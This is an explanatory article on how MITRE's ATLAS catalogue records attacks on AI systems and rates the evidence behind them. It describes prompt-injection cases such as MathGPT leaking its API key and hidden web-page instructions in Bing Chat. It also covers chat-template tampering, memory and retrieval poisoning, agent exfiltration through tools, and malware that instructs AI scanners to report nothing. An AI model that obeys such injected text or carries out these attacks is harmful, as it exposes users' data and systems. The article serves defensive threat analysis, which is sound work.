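# AI attack techniques with no confirmed real-world incident: how threat knowledge bases record them and how to treat them

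## What an AI threat knowledge base records

An AI threat knowledge base is a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. It covers, for example, how someone might corrupt the data a model learns from, copy a private model, or trick an assistant into leaking the files it can read. The best known is ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), which the US non-profit research organisation MITRE publishes for free. Security teams use it to plan tests of their own systems and to describe attacks in terms other teams will recognise.

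MITRE (2023) built ATLAS on "real-world attack observations and realistic demonstrations" from security groups. *ATLAS*, MITRE's short description of the project, also includes "the state of the possible from academic research" among the sources. The knowledge base therefore lists frauds that cost victims millions alongside attacks that, as far as is publicly known, only researchers have carried out.

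### From ATT&CK to ATLAS

ATLAS takes its design from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. When an analyst writes "T1566" in a report, analysts at other companies know it means phishing. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20, released on 13 October 2026, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone. Across all domains, it also covers 182 groups of attackers and 61 of their campaigns.

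In autumn 2020 MITRE and Microsoft, with partners such as IBM, Bosch and NVIDIA, applied the same design to machine learning and published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. The partners renamed it ATLAS at version 2.0 in spring 2021 (Eidson, *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*). ATLAS had 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies when its website opened in June 2021 (MITRE, 2021). By September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025).

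That September release also introduced an evidence rating for techniques, which MITRE calls "technique maturity". Its levels, from furthest from real attacks to closest, are Feasible, Demonstrated and Realized. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the website can now filter by this rating, and credits a single industry project, Secure AI, with helping to add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. It also reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. Any count of ATLAS entries therefore goes out of date quickly.

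### Tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies

A tactic is the goal an attacker pursues at some stage of an attack. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), version 2026.07, lists 16 tactics. Fourteen have a counterpart in ATT&CK, including Initial Access (getting in), Persistence (staying in) and Exfiltration (taking data out). The other two are AI Model Access (reaching a model to query or inspect it) and AI Attack Staging (preparing the attack, for instance by training a stand-in model to practise on). Attackers can do some of that preparation on their own computers, where the defender can't see it.

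A technique is one way to reach a goal, and a sub-technique is a narrower variant. AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010), for example, means getting into a system by tampering with something its builders bring in from outside. It has six sub-techniques, one for each thing the attacker tampers with: hardware, software, data, a model, a container registry (a store of packaged software) or an AI agent's tool.

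One technique can serve several tactics. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky used Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) to get malware past one of the company's own detectors, and MITRE files that step under Defense Evasion. Two fraudsters in China used the same technique to fool a tax office's face recognition, and MITRE files that step under Initial Access.

The catalogue also records mitigations, which *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) defines as security concepts and classes of technology that can stop a technique from succeeding. Its examples include logging who queries a model and an AI bill of materials, which is a list of the models, datasets and other components inside a product.

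Each case study records a single attack as a series of numbered steps, and each step names the technique the attacker used and the tactic it served. In the July 2026 file, case study numbers run from AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0067.

### The systems under attack

A model here is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights. A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. An AI agent is a model that takes actions in several steps by calling tools, which are functions that do things like send an email, read a file or run code. Developers often package tools as MCP servers, named after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents.

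Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives its developer's instructions and everyone else's text in the same stream, with no reliable barrier between them. An ATLAS case study from January 2023 describes a very simple attack of this kind. MathGPT, a public web application, used the language model GPT-3 to turn users' maths questions into Python code, which the application then ran. Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp asked it to ignore the instructions above and write code that displayed the server's environment variables. GPT-3 wrote the code, the application ran it, and the output included the application's secret key for GPT-3.

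The injection is indirect when it arrives inside content the model reads. Kai Greshake of Saarland University showed this in 2023 with Microsoft's Bing Chat. Hidden instructions in a web page the user had open led the chatbot to start coaxing personal information out of them.

Data poisoning is planting data so that a system behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may target the training data or a retrieval store, which is a collection of documents that the system searches when it receives a question. The system adds the best matches to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Memory poisoning is planting instructions in the memory an assistant keeps between conversations.

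These places differ in how hard they are to clean up. An administrator who finds a poisoned document in a retrieval store can delete it. Instructions in memory can come back in later conversations until someone removes them. Poisoned training data is harder to deal with because it affects the model's weights, and MITRE warns that the resulting behaviour may persist after the data is gone.

### One entry, field by field

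Modify Prompt Construction Logic is a sub-technique that MITRE added at the end of July 2026. Its complete entry is short:

| Field | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| id | AML.T0018.003 | Fourth sub-technique (numbering starts at .000) of AML.T0018, Manipulate AI Model |
| name | Modify Prompt Construction Logic | |
| description | One paragraph | How the attack works and what it achieves |
| references | Empty | Place for outside reports and papers |
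| created-date | 2026-07-31 | Date of the entry |
| modified-date | 2026-07-31 | Date of the last edit |
| platforms | Generative AI, Agentic AI | Kinds of system at risk |
| maturity | Demonstrated | Evidence level |
| uuid, object-type | A long code; "technique" | Labels for software that reads the file |

A model that people download usually includes more than its weights. Formats such as GGUF store the weights in the same file as a template, which turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives, adding system instructions and marking who is speaking. An attacker who edits the template can add a hidden instruction to every future prompt. Because this doesn't change the weights, a defender who compares them with the original finds no difference.

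The dates record when MITRE wrote and edited the entry, and the attack may be much older. For example, on the same day in July 2026, MITRE also added a case study of a demonstration that Unit 42, a threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had published in September 2025.

The catalogue uses four values in the platforms field. Besides the two here, it uses Predictive AI, for systems that classify or score things, such as malware detectors, and Enterprise, for the ordinary computing environment around the AI.

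"Demonstrated" means that someone has shown the technique to work in a red-team exercise (a simulated attack to test defences) or on a realistic system. The rating applies only to this entry. The parent technique, Manipulate AI Model, and one sibling, Embed Malware, are rated Realized, while the other two siblings are rated Demonstrated. Someone who reads only the parent's rating will overestimate the evidence for template tampering.

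Because the references field is empty, anyone who wants the evidence behind the rating has to look for it in the case studies. Other entries include references. For AI Agent Tool (AML.T0010.005), rated Realized, MITRE links to a security company's report of a real theft of emails. Neither entry has a field for how often the attack happens, how much damage it does or how much skill it takes.

### Incidents and exercises

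MITRE labels each case study as an incident if a real adversary attacked a system in use, or as an exercise if researchers or a red team carried out the attack to show that it works.

The compromise of PyTorch in December 2022 (AML.CS0015) is an incident. The pre-release Linux version of PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, relied on a package called torchtriton. An unknown attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software. The standard installer gave PyPI priority over other sources, so from 25 to 30 December it fetched the attacker's version.

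MITRE divides the attack into three steps. The malicious package got onto the machine (Initial Access, through the sub-technique AI Software). It then gathered the username, environment variables, SSH login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder (Collection), and sent this data out inside encrypted DNS queries, the lookups computers make to find internet addresses (Exfiltration). PyTorch announced the compromise on 30 December and began removing and renaming the dependency.

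No step in that sequence involves a model. The same attack works against any software project with the same weakness, and ATLAS includes the case because the victims were installing AI software. So even when an entry is based on a real incident, the attack may have worked for reasons unrelated to machine learning.

The replication of GPT-2 in August 2019 (AML.CS0007) is an exercise. OpenAI had built GPT-2, a language model, and held back the full version for fear that people would use it for impersonation, fake news and spam. Before OpenAI released it, researchers at Brown University built their own version using OpenAI's public documentation and the code of Grover, a similar public model. They recreated the training dataset by hand and got computing time through their academic credentials. Their model performed about as well as GPT-2 on most datasets.

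The case involved no break-in, but the catalogue includes it because a hostile group with the same skill and computing power could have done the same thing. The July 2026 file marks all five techniques in the case as Demonstrated, and marks AI Software, the technique used to get into the PyTorch machines, as Realized.

The distinction between the two labels is not always clear. In a 2020 case, researchers from the company spiderSilk found that anyone could register for the private code repository of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company. MITRE marks the case as an incident, but two of its four steps describe what an adversary *could have* done next, and by the definitions above it looks more like an exercise.

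Another incident, from 2025, was a malware sample containing instructions for AI-based scanners to report no malware. Check Point Research found the sample and tried the instructions on several models, but they did not work. So the word "incident" does not guarantee a hostile attacker or a successful attack. It is a decent first filter, but anyone relying on a particular case should read its steps.

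### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

News reports use "AI attack" both for attacks on AI, in which the attacker steals, corrupts or manipulates the victim's AI system, and for attacks with AI, in which the attacker uses a model to carry out the attack and the victim need not run any AI. The question of evidence here concerns attacks on AI.

Attacks that use AI are much better documented, and much of that documentation uses ATT&CK's terms. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK techniques. The most common use, seen in 69% of the accounts, was building attack capabilities, mostly malware.

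Every action fitted an existing category, but Guru and colleagues argue that ATT&CK version 18, which they used, had no entry for an AI agent that runs a whole chain of such actions by itself. Version 20 has since added techniques that MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled" and a campaign entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

ATLAS mainly covers attacks on AI systems, but it also includes attacks that use AI. One example is LAMEHUG, malware that Ukrainian authorities reported in July 2025 and attributed to the Russian state-backed group APT28. On each infected machine, the malware used a language model to write the commands for finding and collecting files. The target was Ukraine's security and defence sector, and the case study mentions no AI system on the victims' side.

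ATLAS also has a sub-technique called Generative AI (AML.T0016.002), which covers attackers obtaining a language model to help with their work. MITRE rates it Realized, which is evidence that attackers use AI, not that they attack AI systems. Counting every Realized entry as an attack on an AI system will therefore overstate how many such attacks are on record.

### Other catalogues

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models and a separate list for applications built on agents. Both are short checklists of broad risk classes for developers. Prompt injection came first in the 2025 edition of the language-model list.

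NIST, the US standards institute, maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems, with a glossary. A new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), came out on 9 November 2026 and is open for comment until 18 December. It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The taxonomy is meant to give later standards a common language.

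The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, or near harm, from AI systems in use. It covers more than security, so accidents with no attacker also qualify. The word "incident" therefore means different things in different catalogues. Language models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can publish malware under the invented name. The database lists this problem as Incident 731. MITRE cites that record in an ATLAS case study on the same problem, and labels the case study an exercise.

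## Why a technique can be listed before any recorded attack

MITRE accepts attacks with no known victim into ATLAS but not into ATT&CK, so only an ATT&CK listing implies that a technique has a known victim.

### Two admission rules

According to *Contribute*, MITRE's instructions for outsiders proposing an entry, ATT&CK takes only techniques that real adversaries have used. MITRE does not add "hypothetical techniques, lab-only proofs of concept" or anything that only red teams have done. A proposal must describe the technique, give evidence of where real adversaries used it, and explain how it differs from the closest existing entries. MITRE may still decline a proposal that does all this. It gives priority to common behaviour with clear public references, and it uses many proposals to improve existing entries instead of creating new ones.

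The rule used to be looser. MITRE (2020), in a paper on the design of ATT&CK, sorted the evidence for a technique into four categories:

- **Reported:** a public source describes real use.
- **Reported, non-public:** the evidence of real use is private, but public sources show that the technique exists.
- **Underreported:** adversaries are probably using the technique, but little information about it gets out. MITRE judged such cases by the credibility of the source.
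- **Unreported:** no source, public or private, describes real use. This category could include published red-team research, and MITRE decided case by case, looking at how useful the technique was and how likely adversaries were to take it up.

MITRE included red-team research because adversaries had been known to adopt published techniques. Under the current wording, ATT&CK would exclude a technique supported only by red-team research.

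ATLAS does not require a technique to have been used in a real attack. Under the definitions MITRE gave its evidence ratings in September 2025, the lowest level, Feasible, is for a technique "shown to work in a research or academic setting". Somebody must therefore have made the attack work, but a laboratory result is enough. For example, ATLAS includes Modify Prompt Construction Logic, the template attack that MITRE rates Demonstrated, on evidence that the current ATT&CK rule excludes.

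When MITRE adds an AI-related technique to ATT&CK, the listing is a sign that someone has used it. For an ATLAS technique, the reader has to check the rating to see whether anyone has.

One practical reason for the lower bar is that there are far fewer reports of attacks on AI systems than on the ordinary networks ATT&CK covers, which intruders have attacked for decades and investigators have written about at length. In September 2025, ATLAS had fewer than a third as many case studies as techniques and sub-techniques, even with exercises counted. The supply of reports is uneven even for ordinary networks. In 2020 MITRE had far fewer reports of advanced groups attacking Linux and Mac computers than Windows ones, so it filled the gap with reports about other attackers who behaved in similar ways.

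### The September 2025 batch

MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS that month, and all but one came out of its work with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity had already compiled an open-source catalogue, the AI Agents Attack Matrix, from its own research into how attackers can manipulate and exploit agents and from other published work. It had presented some of that research at security conferences such as Black Hat. MITRE and Zenity then adapted parts of the matrix for ATLAS.

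Zenity counts 14 entries from this work, seven techniques and seven sub-techniques:

| Technique | Sub-techniques | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | Memory; Thread | Plants instructions that keep influencing an agent, either in later conversations or for the rest of the current one |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | None | Edits a settings file, which changes every agent that shares it |
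| RAG Credential Harvesting | None | Uses a model to find passwords or keys that have ended up in its retrieval store |
| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | None | Takes the logins for other services from an agent's settings |
| Discover AI Agent Configuration | Embedded Knowledge; Tool Definitions; Activation Triggers | Finds out which data an agent can reach, which tools it can call and what sets it running |
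| Data from AI Services | RAG Databases; AI Agent Tools | Gets an organisation's own AI service to fetch internal data |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | None | Gets an agent to send data out through a tool that can write, such as email |

MITRE's list for the release includes one more technique, LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered, which covers injected instructions that stay inactive until a user's action or another event activates them.

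The stated basis for the 14 techniques was research, and Zenity's announcement names no attacker or victim for any of them. Every description uses the phrase "adversaries may", and that wording would be the same whether or not any attacker had used the technique.

MITRE also adapted existing material to cover agents. It renamed LLM Plugin Compromise, which dated from when chatbots had plug-ins, as AI Agent Tool Invocation. The agent techniques and the evidence ratings came out in the same release, which added only one case study, submitted by a user.

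### Who proposes techniques

Zenity contributed through a direct collaboration, but Cunningham and Dotter report that anyone in the community can now propose techniques, mitigations, case studies or broader changes through workflows built by the Secure AI project. Because ATLAS has also moved to monthly releases, a published demonstration could be added within weeks. By comparison, MITRE updates the content of ATT&CK roughly every six months.

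The faster process is also meant for real attacks. Secure AI helped produce the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, a format for analysing new AI security incidents soon after they happen.

Many of the contributors sell security. MITRE says it works on ATLAS with well over 100 organisations. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for this phase of Secure AI, including the security companies CrowdStrike, Fortinet and AttackIQ. The list also includes five banks and a hospital operator, so buyers of security products have a say too.

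A company that sells protection for agents benefits when a well-known catalogue lists attacks on agents, and a place in ATLAS is good publicity. When MITRE accepted a case study from the security company Trend Micro in 2025, Trend Micro announced it as the first in ATLAS to involve both cloud and container infrastructure, and noted that MITRE had accepted only 31 since 2020.

Security companies employ many of the people who look for such attacks. This is more likely to bias which attacks get studied than to make the findings wrong, since other researchers can try to repeat a published demonstration. A company has more reason to research attacks that its product stops than attacks for which nobody sells a defence.

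### The case for listing early

The most practical argument is that defences take time to build. To prevent Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, for example, an organisation has to find out which of its agents can send email or edit shared documents, remove the permissions they don't need and log what they send. This is much easier before hundreds of employees depend on the agents. If attackers do pick up published techniques, as MITRE observed in 2020, listing a technique on publication gives defenders nearly all the time between publication and first use to prepare.

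A shared name also helps people recognise an attack. Suppose that hidden text in a document makes an assistant copy customer records into an outgoing email. An investigator who has never heard of such an attack may well record it as an ordinary leak by the employee whose account the assistant was using. An investigator who has read Zenity's description of the technique would know to check the inputs to the assistant's tools, where stolen data can be part of an action that looks legitimate. An attack that matches no listed technique is also harder to count and to write up as a public case study.

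A catalogue that requires real use also has to wait until at least one victim notices the attack, works out what happened and lets someone publish it. MITRE wrote in 2020 that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, so there could be many victims before the technique is listed.

These arguments are strongest for attacks that criminals or spies would find worthwhile, and weak for those that take great effort and gain little, which may never be used outside the laboratory. In 2020 MITRE gave this as a reason to tie ATT&CK to incidents, because doing so keeps out theoretical techniques that are too difficult or too useless for anyone to bother with. A Feasible rating in ATLAS means that an attack can work, but doesn't indicate whether anyone would want to use it.

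### The case against

ATLAS is growing faster than it used to. MITRE counted 47 techniques and sub-techniques in October 2021. *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, an introduction by the security company Expel, gives totals of 112 in September 2025 and 178 by August 2026. MITRE therefore took almost four years to add 65 entries and eleven months to add the next 66.

The number of mitigations has grown much more slowly. There were 26 in September 2025, and EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, reported 35 in August 2026. This comparison makes things look worse than they are, because one mitigation can work against many techniques. For instance, restricting what an agent's tools can do limits several of the attacks in the September batch. But someone still has to read each new entry, decide whether it applies to their systems and perhaps test it.

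In 2020, MITRE advised ATT&CK users not to aim for 100% coverage or treat the catalogue as a checklist. This advice matters even more for ATLAS, because a team that tries to cover every entry will spend some of its time on attacks with no known victim instead of attacks already in use.

The other objection is that people take a listing as evidence of use, and they clearly do. Expel calls ATLAS a knowledge base of "real-world attacks against AI and machine learning systems", and EC-Council refers to ATLAS's "57 real-world case studies". Yet the case studies include exercises, as Colter and colleagues had made clear in 2024.

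Specialists describe ATLAS in the same way. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes ATLAS as mapping attacks to scenarios "observed in real-world deployments". A manager who reads any of these descriptions could reasonably conclude that criminals are using all 178 entries.

The evidence ratings are the natural reply to both objections. A team can use the filter on the ATLAS website to start with the Realized techniques and keep the rest for planning. Cunningham and Dotter say the filter is meant to let users "better prioritize emerging versus mature threats". This addresses the problem of growth well, since a long catalogue does little harm if people can cut it down to what they need.

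The ratings have done less to stop people from misreading the whole catalogue as real-world attacks. Expel and EC-Council still described it that way in August 2026, at least three months after the filter appeared. Each rating applies to a single entry, so people who quote only a total leave the ratings out. Listing techniques early with a rating still seems the better policy for systems as new as AI agents, because otherwise defenders have no name for an attack until someone has suffered it. But the policy depends on people quoting the rating along with the technique.

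### Attacks that ATLAS leaves out

Other critics think ATLAS lists too little. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) object in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that it "relies on documented attacks rather than forward-looking scenarios". This is accurate if "documented attacks" includes published demonstrations, since ATLAS has no level for an attack that nobody has made to work. Whether this is a fault depends on what the catalogue is for. A team designing a new kind of system needs to think about attacks that nobody has tried yet, but it can do this by analysing its own design. If ATLAS also included untested scenarios, it would grow even faster, and its lowest rating would mean very little.

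Some of Cisco's other criticism is harder to accept. In a table comparing AI security frameworks, Chang and colleagues give ATLAS a "No" for multi-agent systems and tools. That may be fair for attacks on groups of cooperating agents, but not for tools, because MITRE had added the agent techniques, several of which are about tools, three months before the report came out in December 2025. Cisco, which sells AI security products, gives its own framework a "Yes" in all seven rows of the same table.

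Kiribuchi and colleagues make a more specific comparison. They sort attacks on AI into eleven major types, some with subtypes, and look for each one in ATLAS. In June 2025 they found five attacks missing:

- **Attribute inference:** working out a private fact about a person in the training data, such as a medical condition, from the model's outputs and what the attacker already knows about that person.
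- **Property inference:** learning something about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of women in it.
- **Prompt stealing:** reconstructing the prompt behind an output, for example the text that someone used to generate an image.
- **Adversarial fine-tuning:** giving a model further training, often on a small set of examples, so that it loses its safety behaviour.
- **Rowhammer:** reading the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip, which an attacker can use to tamper with a model or help steal it.

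The admission rule does not explain these gaps, because researchers have published working versions of all five attacks and each could have entered ATLAS as Feasible. More likely, nobody had proposed them, or MITRE thought a broader entry covered them. Attribute inference, for example, is close to an existing sub-technique for finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. The comparison is also out of date, because ATLAS has since grown by more than half. It still shows that an attack's absence from ATLAS is poor evidence that the attack doesn't work.

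Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) ran the largest search for threats missing from ATLAS, described in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*. They collected 93 threats, with 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from the research literature. For the literature, they randomly sampled 300 of the 4,820 articles their search returned and used a language model to extract the attack techniques, vulnerabilities and stages of development involved.

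The paper's abstract calls the 26 ATLAS cases "real-world incidents", which is too strong. The paper names GPT-2 among the most targeted models, but the GPT-2 case in ATLAS is the replication at Brown University, which MITRE labels an exercise. The method section describes the cases more accurately as "documented ML attack scenarios", but it also refers to all 93 threats as "real-world" scenarios, including the 55 from research papers. Anyone who cites the study as a count of real attacks will greatly overstate the number.

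Foundjem and colleagues report several threats beyond those ATLAS covered, including model theft through a commercial provider's interface, leaks of memorised training data, and automated methods for writing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). However, ATLAS already had entries called Extract ML Model, LLM Data Leakage and LLM Jailbreak by June 2025, according to the comparison by Kiribuchi and colleagues. At least some of the reported gaps are therefore new ways to carry out techniques already in the catalogue.

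The number of gaps a study finds depends partly on how finely it divides attacks. MITRE's 2020 paper lets the editors of ATT&CK record a new behaviour by adding a technique, adding a sub-technique, or broadening an existing entry. If the editors of ATLAS broaden an entry in the same way, the catalogue covers the attack, but a search for its usual name may find nothing.

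## The three evidence levels and how many techniques reach each

MITRE assigns an evidence level to all 178 entries in the July 2026 ATLAS file (101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques). It rates 68 Realized, 92 Demonstrated and 18 Feasible. By these ratings, 110 entries (62%) have no recorded real-world attack.

### What each level requires

MITRE introduced the ratings in September 2025 and described them as "the level of evidence behind the technique's use". Each level has a one-sentence definition:

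| Level | What someone must have done | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Made the technique work in a research or academic setting | Infer Training Data Membership: working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data |
| Demonstrated | Made it work in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI-enabled system | Physical Countermeasures: getting hold of stickers, disguises or lights that confuse a model or its sensors |
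| Realized | Used it as a threat actor in a real-world incident against an AI-enabled system | Evade AI Model: getting past a model that recognises things such as faces or malware |

Feasible and Demonstrated differ in how closely the target resembles a system in use. If researchers train a small model in their laboratory and then work out what was in its training data, the attack is Feasible. If a red team fools a commercial product, as MITRE's red team did with a face identification service in 2020, the attack is Demonstrated. Many tests fall in between, and someone has to judge whether the target was realistic enough to count as Demonstrated.

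A technique has to work to be rated Feasible or Demonstrated, but Realized requires only that a threat actor has used it. The 2025 malware sample that contained instructions for AI scanners is an incident in ATLAS, although the instructions failed on the models that Check Point tried. Such an attack fits the wording for Realized but not for either lower level. Most Realized techniques have no doubt worked for somebody, but the rating doesn't guarantee it.

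A technique can stay at the lowest maturity level, Feasible, for years or enter the catalogue at the highest, Realized. Nine of the 18 Feasible entries date from 2021, while ten of the 33 entries from 2026 are already Realized. The ratings therefore don't necessarily reflect age, although the name "technique maturity" suggests they do, and Cunningham and Dotter present the website's filter as a way to separate emerging threats from mature ones.

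### Ratings by type of system

| Platform | Entries | Feasible | Demonstrated | Realized | Share Realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 61 | 4 | 24 | 33 | 54% |
| Predictive AI | 70 | 10 | 26 | 34 | 49% |
| Generative AI | 92 | 11 | 47 | 34 | 37% |
| Agentic AI | 119 | 14 | 63 | 42 | 35% |
| All entries | 178 | 18 | 92 | 68 | 38% |

The platform rows add up to more than 178 because one entry can apply to several kinds of system. MITRE lists every generative technique as an agentic one too, which makes sense because AI agents generally run on language models.

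Agentic AI has the most Realized entries, with 42, but that count can overstate how well attacks on agents are documented. Thirty of those entries also apply to predictive AI, and the incident behind the rating need not have involved an agent. For example, the 30 include AI Software, the sub-technique behind the PyTorch compromise, which involved no agent.

The 59 entries that apply only to generative or agentic AI are a better guide. MITRE rates 12 of them Realized, 43 Demonstrated and 4 Feasible, so 20% are Realized, compared with 47% in the rest of the catalogue.

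Four of the 12 Realized entries are about prompts: LLM Prompt Injection, its sub-technique Direct, LLM Prompt Crafting and LLM Jailbreak. Indirect prompt injection has only reached Demonstrated.

The remaining eight are about agents, and five cover different aspects of the same kind of attack. For example, an attacker publishes a malicious tool, the tool enters the victim's supply chain, and the victim's agent runs it. One malicious tool could account for all five ratings, so the number of Realized entries is a poor guide to the number of incidents.

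Another 49 entries apply only to the ordinary computing environment around the AI, and 22 of them are Realized. They include Valid Accounts (logging in with someone else's credentials) and Reverse Shell (making the victim's computer connect to the attacker's and take commands from it), both of which intruders used long before there were language models. Excluding these 22 leaves 46 of the 68 Realized entries. That is a better starting point for estimating how much of ATLAS describes real attacks on AI systems, although the 46 still include conventional attacks like the PyTorch compromise.

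The platform labels contain at least one probable mistake. MITRE lists Web Session Cookie (AML.T0091.001), which it added in June 2026, only under Predictive AI, but the description covers using stolen cookies to access chat histories, customer support systems and agent control panels. A few mistakes like this would shift the counts slightly without changing the pattern.

### Ratings by year

| Year of creation | Entries | Feasible | Demonstrated | Realized | Share Realized |
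|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 59 | 9 | 23 | 27 | 46% |
| 2022 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 2023 | 18 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 56% |
| 2024 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2025 | 62 | 2 | 44 | 16 | 26% |
| 2026 (to July) | 33 | 6 | 17 | 10 | 30% |

Of the entries from 2021 to 2024, 51% are Realized. For 2025 and 2026 together the figure is 27%.

Time probably explains some of this gap, because attackers take a while to adopt a technique and investigators take a while to notice and report its use. But if time explained all of it, the 2026 entries should have a lower share than the 2025 entries, and their share is slightly higher.

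Of the 15 entries that MITRE added in September 2025, mostly from Zenity's research, 14 are Demonstrated in the July 2026 file. The exception, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, is Realized.

The creation dates are only approximate. All 59 entries from 2021 are dated 13 May 2021, but MITRE counted only 47 techniques and sub-techniques in October of that year, so it probably added at least a dozen of them to the public catalogue later. A date can also be too late: LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered has a creation date in November 2025, although MITRE announced it in September. The dates are good enough for comparing 2021 with 2025, but not for working out how long a technique took to reach its first incident.

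### What a rating leaves out

A technique needs only one incident to be rated Realized. In AI Service API (AML.T0096), for example, an attacker controls malware on a victim's computer by hiding commands in the normal traffic of an AI service. MITRE's only reference for it is a Microsoft report on a single backdoor, SesameOp. Phishing, one of the most common attacks, has the same rating, so a defender can't use the level to tell a common attack from a rare one.

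The level also doesn't show how often an attack succeeds when someone tries it. Kaspersky researchers got most of their modified files past their own company's malware detector, but getting one in a hundred past it would still have shown that the technique can work.

The incident label also doesn't show how much harm an attack did. The two fraudsters who fooled the tax office's face recognition in Shanghai collected $77 million. In California, a man in wigs got past ID.me's automated identity checks, filed at least 180 false unemployment claims and received at least $3.4 million. ATLAS lists both cases as incidents, along with the malware sample whose instructions to AI scanners didn't work.

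Some exercises point to risks for many people. In 2021, researchers found 54 Android apps with models that an attacker could have backdoored, including apps for face authentication and financial services. MITRE marks the case as an exercise, so by itself it can't support an evidence level above Demonstrated.

Ratings also have no date, so an old incident supports a Realized rating as well as a recent one does. In March 2016, for example, users of the message board 4chan got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. By definition, a rating can only rise, because later events can't change the fact that someone has used a technique. After Stumpp's attack on MathGPT, the developers filtered some prompts and replaced the exposed key, but fixes like these don't affect a rating.

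The date of an entry's last edit doesn't show when anyone last reviewed its evidence. For 156 of the 178 entries, that date is 27 May 2026, which looks like a bulk edit.

The most serious gap is that an entry has no field for the evidence behind its rating. Of the 68 Realized entries, 57 have no references, and the references in the others may only explain how the technique works. LLM Jailbreak, for example, has 14 references, ten of which are research papers. To find the evidence, the reader usually has to search the case studies for an incident that lists the technique among its steps.

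The incidents differ a lot in how well outsiders can check them. Among the first 18 case studies (AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0017), MITRE marks six as incidents and twelve as exercises. The case study of the ID.me fraud, one of the six incidents, has seven references, including US Justice Department announcements of a man's indictment and of his sentence of six years and nine months for this and another fraud.

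Another of the six is the poisoning of VirusTotal, a site where people share malware samples. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed that someone had submitted many near-identical versions of one ransomware program in a short time. MITRE lists the attacker as "Unknown" and gives no references. Under the definition of Realized, this incident counts as much as a fraud that ended in a prison sentence.

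### When a parent has a higher rating than its sub-techniques

Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002) means collecting public datasets, models and related files that help in planning an attack. MITRE rates it Realized, but rates its three sub-techniques (Datasets, Models and AI Agent Configuration) Demonstrated. These ratings seem contradictory, since an attacker who collected artifacts must have collected some specific kind.

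There are two likely explanations. The parent is broader than its sub-techniques combined, because it also covers the software an organisation uses to train and run its models. Alternatively, nobody outside may have known exactly what the attacker had collected, in which case MITRE could only record the parent.

Two other techniques have a higher rating than any of their sub-techniques. Develop Capabilities (AML.T0017) is rated Realized and covers anything an attacker builds for an operation, such as a website with misleading content. Its only sub-technique, Adversarial AI Attacks, covers building attacks on models and is rated Demonstrated. An ordinary malicious website would be enough to justify the parent's rating, so the rating alone doesn't show that criminals have been caught developing their own attacks on models. The other technique is Phishing (AML.T0052), which is Realized, while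 one of its two AI-specific sub-techniques is Demonstrated and the other is Feasible.

Twenty-five techniques have sub-techniques. No sub-technique has a higher rating than its parent, as expected, because anyone who uses a sub-technique is also using the parent. For 16 of the 25, at least one sub-technique has a lower rating, so it is safest to treat the parent's rating as an upper limit. A defender worried about a specific attack should use the rating of the sub-technique that matches it. If none matches, the parent's rating shows only that someone has used the technique in some form.

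### Why an easy technique can have a low rating

Many companies publish papers about their AI, and reading them is an easy way to prepare an attack. MITRE has three sub-techniques for this. Pre-Print Repositories, which covers papers posted online before peer review, is Demonstrated. Journals and Conference Proceedings is only Feasible, and so is Technical Blogs, even though an attacker who can read a preprint can also read a conference paper or a blog.

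The difference is in what somebody has put on record. Reading a paper on a publisher's website leaves no trace on the target's systems, and criminals rarely explain how they did their background reading, but researchers do. For example, a Palo Alto Networks team that tested a detector of malware traffic said it had built a practice model from a published paper, which MITRE cites as a preprint. An exercise like this can raise a technique to Demonstrated, but the technique reaches Realized only if somebody finds out what a real attacker read.

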